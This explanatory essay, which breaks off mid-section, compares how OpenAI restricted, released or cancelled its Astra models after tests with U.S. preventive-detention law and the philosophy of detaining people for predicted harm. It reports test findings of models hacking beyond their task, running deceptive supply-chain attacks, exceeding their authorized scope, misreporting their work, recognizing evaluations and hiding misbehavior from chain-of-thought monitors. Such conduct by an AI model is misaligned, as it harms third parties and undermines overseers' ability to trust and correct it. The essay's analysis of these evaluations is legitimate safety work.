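# Acting against an AI model for misbehavior it is only predicted to commit

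## What does it mean to act on a prediction about an AI model?

AI companies usually test a new model before they release it. Sometimes the tests suggest that the model would misbehave in use, for instance by giving a false account of its work or by breaking into computers outside its task. The company may then restrict the model, retrain it or keep it off the market, even though it has not yet harmed anyone. Courts and hospitals do something similar when they detain people for what they might do, although an AI model is software, not a person.

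Here, an AI model is a mathematical function that takes in text or images and produces text. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses this stage to train models to write out a long chain of thought, or working notes, before they answer. Most problems arise when a developer connects such a model to tools like a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model then works as an agent, and its output can delete files or send money.

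Nobody writes down a model's behavior in advance, so a developer has to try the model out to learn what it does. In an evaluation, a tester tries the model under chosen conditions and infers from the results how it will behave later. The company's own staff often use the model for a while (internal deployment) before its release, when outsiders can use it. With a major release, the developer commonly publishes a system card, a long report on the tests.

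Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intends. The word describes conduct and doesn't imply malice or an inner life. In a simulated case from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, which nobody had authorized. OpenAI attributes most such behavior in coding work to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not plainly forbidden as allowed. Misalignment differs from misuse, where the user wants the harm.

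### Three decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A model at that level, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

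The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had tested the model before its release and seen worrying behavior. The system card and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describe the set-up. AISI gave the model a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. Other language models simulated the network and everything on it. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block unsanctioned hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

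In some runs the model left the exercise and attacked outside software projects. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to an open-source project, using invented identities to deceive the developers and making some legitimate contributions first to win their trust. This is a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code spreads to everyone who builds on the project.

How often this happened depended heavily on the wording of the task. The model behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a higher figure the day after AISI published its own account. OpenAI's summary of AISI's findings includes the 60 of 499 but not the 29.2%, so the two figures presumably count different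 sets of runs. The 12% is the safer figure to use in judging the decision to release the model, since the card's change log records no later revision of those findings. Either figure reflects poorly on GPT-6 Astra, because AISI found such attacks more frequent with it than with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, saying that its own tests had found the model less likely to misbehave than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these tests closely resembled AISI's. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test infrastructure, where the model was not supposed to look. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another test, the models met barriers such as an access-denied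 message. The older model looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and the newer one in 19%. Oddly, the honeypot test and AISI's simulation ranked the models in opposite order, even though they put them in such similar situations. OpenAI concedes that a zero on two planted targets provides limited evidence about other tasks, and the AISI result tends to support that.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with automatic monitoring for misaligned behavior wherever outside customers use the model with tools. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, a set of enterprise customers got access first, and ordinary subscribers got it in the following days. OpenAI had also said beforehand that only a group of testers would initially get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The monitoring was less reassuring than it might have been, because OpenAI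 had found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorized scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model tried to hide what it had or had not done during a task, and that it used outside services in ways that went beyond its assignment without asking anyone. Gangwar gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model was.

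On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the company's safety overview point by point. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognized it was being tested. Mowshowitz sees the similar scores as a setback, reasoning that tests become more misleading and the challenge greater over time.

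It is unclear what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. After cancelling a release, a developer can still use the weights in-house, train them further or delete them. OpenAI seems to have made no public statement about which it did. Gangwar writes that the company meant to focus on the safety of future models, and thinks a later launch is still possible. Other models numbered 6.1 did come out. Willison (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.1 Sol in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists GPT-6.1 Terra. But version numbers don't prove that models share weights, so these models may not share Astra's, and GPT-6.2 Astra may not be a repaired GPT-6.1.

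OpenAI seems to have decided whether to release each model by comparing it with those it already had on the market. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's tests and was released, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse and was held back, and GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well and was released. This is a guess from three cases, and AISI's result doesn't fit it, because GPT-6 Astra did worse on that test than the models before it. Such a rule could also allow the release of a model that improves on its predecessor but is still too dangerous.

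### Observed, predicted and realized misbehavior

GPT-6 Astra did not attack anybody in these cases. Talking as if it had confuses three kinds of claims that need different evidence. Observed misbehavior is what a model did in a test. Predicted misbehavior is what someone expects it to do in use. Realized misbehavior is what it has done in the world that left somebody worse off.

The 60 runs are observed misbehavior, so there is little to dispute about what the model did in that set-up. A forecast requires further assumptions about how often real work resembles the test and whether the model would act the same way when the situation is real. Suppose, for illustration, that customers give the model a million tasks a day, and that one in 100,000 is a hard hacking exercise with an internet connection left open. That makes ten such tasks a day. At a rate of 12%, the forecast is 1.2 attacks a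 day. At 0.4%, the rate with the clearer instructions, it is one attack every 25 days. Both forecasts assume that the filters are off, as they were in AISI's test, but customers get the model with its safeguards in place.

The second assumption is also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its chain of thought that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, AISI's results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. AISI did not know whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had written, incorrectly, that parts of their environment were simulated, and had then acted outside the limits set for them.

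OpenAI tried to make a test that comes closer to a forecast. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next turn, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor then graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). This is a real forecast, but a narrow one. OpenAI says it applies more to use inside the company than to public use, because the two kinds of work differ.

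The examples of misbehavior that reached the real world come from other models. AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times across several of them, with a live internet connection. It found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters disabled, took the other 2. Willison describes a run in which the agent sent a software project code that contained hidden instructions, and a second agent then pretended to have reviewed the code. None of this surprised Willison, since AISI had deliberately supplied the internet access and turned the filters off.

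Whether these 19 actions count as realized misbehavior is a matter of taste. Because the targets were real, the actions are better evidence than a simulation would be of how the models behave when they could do real damage. But as far as anyone has reported, the attempts failed and did none. A strict definition excludes them, which seems right as long as one remembers how close they came to being realized misbehavior.

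In September, the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI could not base its decisions on harm from public use. It had observations and forecasts for both models, and it released one and cancelled the other.

### Prevention, and the measures available

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a preventive measure, not a punishment. Punishment responds to a past act and presupposes someone who deserves it, whereas a preventive measure is meant to stop future harm and has no purpose once the danger has gone. The false reports that the model produced in testing mattered to OpenAI as evidence about what customers would get in October.

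The vocabulary of machine learning slightly blurs the distinction between prevention and punishment. OpenAI writes that its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, but a penalty in training is a low score that makes the behavior less likely next time, whether or not anyone is to blame. Prevention can also follow a real incident without becoming punishment. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models working on difficult ExploitGym problems were part of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI put strict controls on its training and testing to prevent another incident, and paused work that did not comply until it did.

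A developer who distrusts a model has a range of preventive measures to choose from, which differ a great deal in what they cost:

- It can train the model further, so that the unwanted behavior becomes rarer.
- It can put filters around the model that block certain requests or actions.
- It can monitor the model's work, by machine or by human reviewers, and halt a task that goes wrong.
- It can narrow the model's permissions, or have it ask the user before consequential steps such as a purchase. (In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, instructions on when to ask first brought GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes down from 18.8% to 8.0%, and GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.)
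- It can limit who may use the model, or keep its most dangerous abilities for a few vetted customers.
- It can restrict the model inside the company, as OpenAI did for an initial period before its own programmers got wider access to GPT-6 Astra.
- It can postpone the release or cancel it.
- It can withdraw a model that is already in service.
- It can delete the weights, after which nobody can run the model again unless a copy survives elsewhere.

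Developers seldom release a model without safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with further training, filters, monitoring and limits on access, which is a different decision from releasing the model without these safeguards.

### How much a flag is worth

When a test flags a model as dangerous, the probability that the model is dangerous depends on how accurate the test is and how common dangerous models are. People tend to overlook the second factor.

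The base rate is the share of a population that would do the harm if nobody intervened. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, which is what a decision-maker wants to know. The other flagged cases are false alarms.

A hypothetical test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which sounds good. We can apply it to 10,000 imaginary models, once with a base rate of 1% and once with 20%.

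| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models | 100 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous models flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Safe models | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Safe models flagged (false alarms) | 495 | 400 |
| All flagged models | 585 | 2,200 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 82% |
| Dangerous share of the models cleared | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The test is the same in both columns. With a base rate of 1%, though, there are so many safe models that even a 5% error rate among them yields 495 false alarms, which swamp the 90 correct flags. As a formula:

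positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. A flag is 18 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, or about 82%. A clean result is less reassuring where danger is common, as the last row of the table shows.

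This calculation is harder to apply to GPT-6.1 Astra than to the 10,000 imaginary models, for two reasons. First, nobody has a large population of comparable models in which to count the dangerous ones, so any base rate is a judgment. Second, the calculation treats each model as either dangerous or safe, but real models misbehave at rates that depend on the situation. GPT-6 Astra's rate, for example, varied between 12% and 0.4% depending on the wording. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as dangerous before doing the calculation.

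The same arithmetic applies to monitoring single actions, where base rates are even lower. OpenAI's monitor reserves severity level 4 for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that, apart from synthetic cases created to test the monitor, every flag at that level has been a false alarm, so the positive predictive value is zero so far. Models may not form such plans, or the monitor may be missing them. We cannot tell which from the false alarms, because positive predictive value covers only the cases a test flags, not the ones it misses.

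## When does the law allow people to be detained for what they might do?

A court may have to release someone even if it believes they are likely to commit a crime. American law does allow the government to detain some people for what they might do, including some defendants awaiting trial, some people with mental disorders, carriers of contagious diseases and, in wartime, people whom the government regards as a threat. Outside wartime, the government generally has to show more than a high probability of harm.

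The Supreme Court worked out most of the rules in four cases between 1987 and 2002. All four concern the constitutional ban on taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. The Court reads this ban as requiring fair procedure and also as forbidding some kinds of detention, however fair the procedure is.

### Detention before trial

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987), two men accused of leading a Mafia family challenged the Bail Reform Act of 1984. Judges had traditionally refused bail mainly to stop defendants from fleeing or threatening witnesses. Congress was worried about crimes by people out on bail, and the Act let federal judges detain an arrestee to protect the public as well. It works as follows:

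1. Prosecutors can ask for detention only in serious cases, such as crimes of violence, offenses punishable by life imprisonment or death, serious drug offenses, and cases against certain repeat offenders.
2. They must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the arrestee committed the crime charged.
3. The arrestee gets a prompt hearing, with the right to have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's.
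4. The judge weighs the seriousness of the charge, the strength of the evidence, the arrestee's background and the danger that release would pose.
5. The government must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety.
6. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and the arrestee can appeal at once.

Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro faced 29 counts, including fraud and extortion. Prosecutors described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Cafaro as one of its captains. The prosecutors relied largely on wiretaps and two witnesses who would tie Salerno to murder conspiracies. Salerno offered character witnesses and a letter from his doctor, while Cafaro dismissed the recorded conversations as "tough talk". The trial judge detained both men. He reasoned that the family's illegal businesses needed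 constant attention, so its leaders would keep running them if released, and that running them involved beatings and murder. An appeals court reversed the order, reasoning that criminal law holds people accountable for what they have done, not for what they may do.

The Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. It asked whether the detention was punishment, which the government may not impose before a conviction. Unless Congress openly meant to punish, the answer depends on whether the restriction can rationally serve some other purpose and whether it is excessive for that purpose. Congress wanted to prevent danger to the public, which the Court considered a legitimate aim. The Court did not find the detention excessive, because the Act covered only the most serious crimes and gave the arrestee a prompt hearing. The Speedy Trial Act also limited how long the detention could last,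 and jailers had to keep detainees apart from convicts where practicable. The Court therefore considered the detention "regulatory" rather than punishment.

The Court then asked whether due process forbids detaining people because they are dangerous, no matter how good the reason. The two men argued that the government may not normally detain anyone before a finding of guilt. The Court accepted this as a general rule but listed many exceptions it had already approved, including dangerous juveniles after arrest, defendants unfit to stand trial, and mentally ill people who endanger the public (*Addington v. Texas*, 1979). It concluded that once the government has proved that an arrestee poses "an identified and articulable threat", a court may stop the arrestee from carrying it out.

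The Court decided only that the Act can sometimes operate lawfully, because Salerno and Cafaro had challenged it as a whole and so had to show that it never could. The Court did not decide how long a detention could last before it became punishment.

Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent rests on the presumption of innocence. If a judge detains a defendant as dangerous and a jury then acquits him, the government has to release him. Otherwise it would be imprisoning him for crimes he has not committed, on weaker proof than a criminal trial requires. But in law he was just as innocent the day before the trial. Marshall concluded that only the untried charge made the earlier detention possible, when it should have been evidence only that there would be a trial. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented separately, pointed out that if the two men were dangerous, they had been so before anyone charged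 them and would remain so after an acquittal. He was prepared to accept a brief detention of someone who was virtually certain to kill, but he would have given no weight to whether that person had been charged.

This is hard to answer as a point about prediction, although the majority cited a finding by Congress that people arrested for these crimes are far more likely than others to be dangerous afterwards. The majority's better reply is that requiring an arrest limits the power to detain. A government that could detain anyone it could show to be dangerous would have a reason to investigate everyone. Requiring an arrest removes that reason, even if an arrest is a crude predictor of danger.

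Marshall also pointed to what happened to Cafaro. Before the Court agreed to hear the case, Cafaro became a government informant, and prosecutors consented to his release on a $1 million bond. The government apparently no longer considered him a threat. Marshall thought this showed how much power the authorities gain when they can imprison people on a prediction. At the least, it suggests that officials can change their claims about whether someone is dangerous to suit their own purposes.

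### Why dangerousness alone is not enough

Five years later, in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far *Salerno* reached. Terry Foucha had been charged with aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Four years later, a hospital panel reported no sign of mental illness since his admission and recommended his conditional release. One doctor who examined him thought he had probably had a drug-induced psychosis and had recovered from it. Foucha still had an antisocial personality, which the doctor regarded as untreatable but not as a mental disease, and he had been in several fights at the hospital. The doctor said only that he would not feel comfortable certifying that Foucha would not be dangerous. This was enough to send Foucha back under Louisiana law, because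 he had to prove that he was not dangerous.

The Supreme Court ruled for Foucha by five votes to four, holding that a state may detain someone after an insanity verdict only as long as he is both mentally ill and dangerous. Louisiana relied on *Salerno*, but the Court found that Foucha's case was different. He had no hearing at which the state had to prove anything, his detention had no time limit, and no witness had positively said that he would be a danger. If he had assaulted people in the hospital, Louisiana could have prosecuted him for it. The Court also worried that the state's argument would equally justify holding any convict who had finished his sentence but had a personality disorder that might lead to crime.

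*Foucha* is most safely read as ruling that dangerousness alone does not justify holding someone indefinitely. The summary people sometimes give, that dangerousness alone never justifies detention, slightly overstates the ruling. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote was needed for the majority, wrote separately that a state might still confine a sane person after an insanity verdict if the kind and length of detention fitted a pressing safety concern.

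Kansas tested that limit with a law that let the state commit "sexually violent predators". These were people who had been convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offense and who had a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made them likely to commit more. The state first used the law against Leroy Hendricks, who had repeatedly molested children since the 1950s and was about to leave prison after nearly ten years. He testified that he could not control the urge when he was under stress, and that only his death would be sure to stop him. A jury found beyond a reasonable doubt that he met the definition.

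In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, again by five to four. The majority repeated that a finding of dangerousness is ordinarily not enough to justify indefinite confinement. The state must also prove another factor, such as a mental illness or abnormality, that limits commitment to people who cannot control the danger they pose. The factor need not be something psychiatrists call a mental illness, since legislatures may define their own legal terms.

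This left the question of how little control over his behavior a person must have before the state can commit him. Michael Crane had exposed himself to an attendant in a tanning salon and, half an hour later, grabbed a clerk in a video store and threatened to rape her. Psychologists diagnosed exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder, but the state's own experts agreed that he had some ability to control his behavior. Kansas's highest court therefore threw out his commitment. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", but not a complete lack of control.

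The Court wanted to distinguish people like Hendricks from "the dangerous but typical recidivist", whom the state should deal with by prosecution. It cited a finding that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. If that diagnosis were enough, a state could continue to detain about half of its male prisoners after their sentences ended.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that control is the wrong thing to look for. He imagined a man who controls himself perfectly well but is plainly dangerous, because he has the delusion that every woman he meets is inviting crude sexual advances. The example is good, but the purpose behind the rule may still be sound. The state can normally leave a dangerous person free because the threat of punishment gives him a reason to behave. Hendricks couldn't respond to that threat because of his urges, and Scalia's man wouldn't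 respond to it because he doesn't think he is doing anything wrong. "Serious difficulty in controlling behavior" is perhaps just a clumsy description of people whom the criminal law can't deter.

### Whether "regulatory" is only a label

Whether a detention is lawful depends largely on whether a court classes it as punishment. Hendricks argued that Kansas was punishing him a second time for the same crime, and under a law passed after he committed it. The Constitution forbids both, but only for punishment, so the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both objections once it decided that his commitment was civil. The Court reasoned that Kansas was not seeking retribution, because the state used his past crimes only as evidence of his condition and didn't have to prove criminal intent. It also reasoned that Kansas was not trying to deter, because people who can't control themselves are unlikely to respond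 to threats.

Critics say this renames the detention without changing its effect. Marshall had complained in *Salerno* that a legislature could turn any punishment into "regulation" by redefining it. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the violent crime and that much of it happens at night, then imposing a dusk-to-dawn curfew on the unemployed. By the majority's reasoning, the curfew would be constitutional because it isn't meant to punish and preventing crime is a legitimate aim.

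Justice Stephen Breyer made this criticism more concrete in his dissent in *Hendricks*. He accepted that a state may commit people like Hendricks. But Kansas held them in the psychiatric wing of a prison hospital. It also conceded that Hendricks's condition was treatable, yet offered him no treatment until his prison term ended. Breyer argued that when a state believes a condition is treatable but delays treatment until further confinement becomes necessary, the confinement looks like punishment.

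The reply is that the label is only part of the test, because the Court also asks whether a detention is excessive for its purpose and whether the danger outweighs the person's liberty. Marshall's curfew would probably fail this part of the test, because nobody would have found that any particular unemployed person was dangerous. *Foucha* supports this reply more strongly than the hypothetical undermines it. Louisiana could not punish Foucha after acquitting him, so his detention could only be preventive, and the Court still ruled against the state.

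The label also obliges the state to release someone it holds only as dangerous once the danger has passed, whereas a convict serves out his sentence even if he has become harmless. But tying detention to danger also removes the upper limit, because a danger has no fixed end. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote Kansas needed, warned that the law might in practice mean confinement for life, since doctors would hesitate to declare a pedophile safe.

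The critics seem right that calling detention regulatory makes little difference to the person detained and takes away protections he would have as a criminal defendant. They are less convincing when they suggest that regulatory detention has no limits, because courts attach conditions that limit it. Preventive detention without those conditions is hard to justify.

### Quarantine and wartime detention

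Quarantine involves no accusation. Health officials can confine a person with a contagious disease who has done nothing wrong and doesn't want to hurt anyone, because that person could infect others just by being near them. The Court used this example in *Hendricks* to answer the argument that confinement without treatment must be punishment. It said a state can hardly have a punitive purpose when it confines people with an untreatable and highly contagious disease, and cited a 1902 decision that upheld a Louisiana health board's quarantine powers.

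Officials isolate people who are known to be infected and quarantine people who may have been exposed, so many of those in quarantine turn out to be healthy. The law can tolerate a rate of false alarms that would be unacceptable in a criminal court because quarantine is usually short, and because a test or the passage of time shows who was infected. In Hendricks's case, neither a test nor waiting could show that he had become safe. Quarantine is therefore a good argument that detention need not be punishment, but a much weaker one for detention without a fixed end.

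Security detention, where a government holds people it considers a threat to the state, is the most contested kind. In *Salerno*, the Court described it as the situation where society's interest is at its peak. It cited *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), which approved a power to detain citizens of an enemy country in wartime without court review, and *Moyer v. Peabody* (1909), in which a state governor had jailed a man without probable cause during an insurrection. Neither case had the safeguards that the Court relied on to uphold the Bail Reform Act. There was no neutral judge, and the government did not have to prove that the particular person was dangerous.

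In an emergency, a government may have no time for hearings. That can justify detaining people without them for days, but the justification weakens as the weeks pass. During the Second World War, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent without individual hearings, most of them U.S. citizens, and Congress apologized in 1988. Marshall's dissent quotes a 1950 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson on whether to grant bail to convicted leaders of the American Communist Party. Jackson wrote that even if they would take every chance to help Communist countries, jailing people for "anticipated but as yet uncommitted crimes" was hard to reconcile with American legal tradition.

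### The recurring conditions, and OpenAI's decisions

The detentions the Court has approved outside wartime tend to share five conditions. OpenAI owed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra none of these protections, because due process protects people, and only from the government. The comparison still shows which checks the company's decisions had and which they lacked.

The first condition is a triggering act or circumstance: an arrest for a serious crime, a sexual offense together with a mental abnormality, or exposure to a disease. Officials therefore can't screen the whole population for dangerous people. OpenAI required no such trigger. It made all its Astra models go through alignment tests before its staff could use them widely, whether or not anyone had reason to suspect them. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results then gave the company a reason to act. Testing every model is probably right, since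 the main objection to screening everybody is that it harms innocent people.

The harm must also be specific and serious. The Bail Reform Act is limited to certain grave charges, and a doctor's reluctance to vouch for Foucha was not enough to keep him detained. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra met this condition fairly well, because the company had identified a particular danger, the model's hacking ability, and restricted access to that ability. The case against GPT-6.1 Astra was vaguer. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work are serious faults in an agent, but the resulting harm could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

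The third condition, an individual hearing, had only a partial equivalent. OpenAI judged each model on its own test results, not as a member of a suspicious class. But the company owned the models, ran the tests and interpreted the results, so there was no neutral judge. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI did at least supply outside evidence. Nobody was assigned to argue for the models, although OpenAI's commercial interest may have partly made up for this. Gangwar writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to find it safe.

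Courts also ask whether a milder measure would be enough. Under the Bail Reform Act, a judge may detain someone as dangerous only if no conditions of release would keep other people reasonably safe, and in *Foucha* the Court noted that Louisiana could have used ordinary prosecution. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra closely resembles release on bail. The model's monitoring system can stop activity that may be unauthorized, and OpenAI planned to expand access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities from the first testers to more users, for defensive work, through a program called Daybreak Blue. It is unclear whether the company considered similar conditions for GPT-6.1 Astra before it cancelled the release. If it didn't, it skipped the search for a milder measure that is central to the Bail Reform Act.

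The last condition is a time limit. The Speedy Trial Act caps detention before trial, and a Kansas court could commit someone like Hendricks for at most a year before the state had to prove its case again. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra inside the company was similarly meant to last only for an initial period. However, OpenAI apparently set no date for reconsidering its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Davis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short note on the Wall Street Journal's report, that OpenAI will investigate the model's failures and use the same base model, normally the version that exists before the later stages of training, for further research. If Davis is right, OpenAI dropped the product but kept its base model, and a successor built on that base could come up for release without anyone having reconsidered GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

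## Is it wrong to restrain someone for what they have not done, and does that hold for a model?

Some philosophers and legal scholars think it is wrong to detain a responsible adult for a predicted crime, even when the law allows it and the prediction is accurate. They argue that the person could still decide not to commit the crime. Whether anything similar holds for an AI model depends on exactly why detaining the person is wrong.

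### The objection that people can still choose

In *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, Corrado (1996) describes the intuition behind the objection, which is that someone who can still choose and act freely has not yet forfeited the right to do so. A man who seems likely to commit a robbery next month may decide not to. If the state locks him up now, it takes away his chance to change his mind and treats him like a dangerous animal.

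Mayson (2018), in *Dangerous Defendants*, counts the philosopher Antony Duff among those who reject purely preventive detention because it treats people as less than autonomous moral beings. Duff thinks citizens owe one another some reassurance that they can be trusted. This might justify restraining a defendant who has shown he would flee or obstruct his trial, but Duff does not extend it to detaining people as generally dangerous. Morse (2011), in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, would let the state detain people only as deserved punishment for a crime or because of a genuine mental disorder. He accepts that this would make the public somewhat less safe.

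In 1970, the law professor Laurence Tribe attacked an early proposal for preventive detention on different grounds. In the passages Mayson quotes, he objects that nobody could confidently predict which defendants would commit crimes. Better predictions weaken that objection but not Duff's and Morse's, because we can be almost certain that someone will do something, such as a friend keeping a promise, and still think she has a choice.

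It is hard to explain why a person's freedom should rule out detention in particular. Corrado points out that the state already restricts innocent people's freedom through taxes, military service and zoning. He thinks it is hard to say what the intuition against detention means without resorting to platitudes.

Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, considers several more precise versions of the objection. On one version, the state disrespects people whenever it treats them as it would treat creatures that can't reason, but a barrier down the middle of a highway treats drivers that way and nobody minds. On another, what matters is how the state treats someone overall, so it could detain him respectfully as long as it also offered therapy that appeals to his reason.

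The objection that preventive detention is disrespectful because it acts on a prediction that someone will behave badly would also seem to condemn some harmless practices. Douglas imagines a state that expects very rich people to evade more tax than others and therefore closes off some of their ways of doing it. The state is predicting moral failure, but it doesn't seem to insult the rich. A narrower version of the objection condemns only predictions based on things people aren't responsible for, such as their age or sex. That would rule out many real detentions, but not the detention of someone who has announced what he plans to do. Douglas finds no version that condemns all preventive detention without also condemning harmless practices.

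Douglas may dismiss one version of the disrespect objection too quickly. Opponents could say that acting on a prediction is disrespectful only when it seriously harms the person. Douglas answers that if the disrespect lies in the motive, the size of the harm shouldn't matter. But a highway barrier takes away one option and leaves the driver free to go elsewhere, whereas a cell takes away nearly all of a person's options, most of them unrelated to the feared crime. That loss seems to be a large part of what people object to, whether or not "disrespect" is the right word for it. If so, the objection is strong against prison and much weaker against an ankle monitor.

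### Quarantine without blame

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso defend preventive detention by comparing it with quarantine. In *Crime Protection and Compassion*, Pereboom (2021) rejects "basic desert", the idea that someone who knowingly does wrong deserves to suffer for it whether or not any good comes of it. If nobody deserves punishment in that sense, the state needs another reason to confine dangerous people. Pereboom and Caruso think we may confine a dangerous offender without blaming him, as we confine the carrier of a deadly disease. Caruso defends this idea at length in *Rejecting Retributivism*. According to *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of the book, he bases the power to confine people on the right of self-defense and the social benefits of preventing crime.

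The comparison with quarantine affects how the state should treat detainees. Douglas notes that people normally think officials should make a quarantine as mild as possible and treat the disease, and that some think officials should also pay compensation. Detention on these terms would be much gentler than prison.

The usual reply is that an infection isn't a choice. Denise Meyerson, a legal scholar whom Douglas quotes, argues that carriers can't control whether they spread a disease, so isolating them does not deny them a chance to choose differently. Her argument is weaker than it sounds, since many carriers could choose to stay at home. But there is a real difference between an infection and a choice, and how much it matters depends on free will. Pereboom and Caruso doubt that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame, so they can treat a dangerous character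 much as they would an infection. Someone who believes in that kind of free will has little reason to accept the comparison. Another problem is that health officials quarantine people who have done nothing at all. If the state may do the same with anyone dangerous enough, something other than the comparison has to limit its power.

Quarantine suits a model better than it suits a person. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra was to blame for its false reports before holding it back, and further training is a fair equivalent of treatment. However, a person can usually leave quarantine after waiting long enough, while a model doesn't change in storage, so waiting alone wouldn't make it safer to release.

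### Conduct that makes someone liable to restraint

Other defenders of detention accept that people are responsible for their actions, and ask what someone would have to do to lose part of the usual protection.

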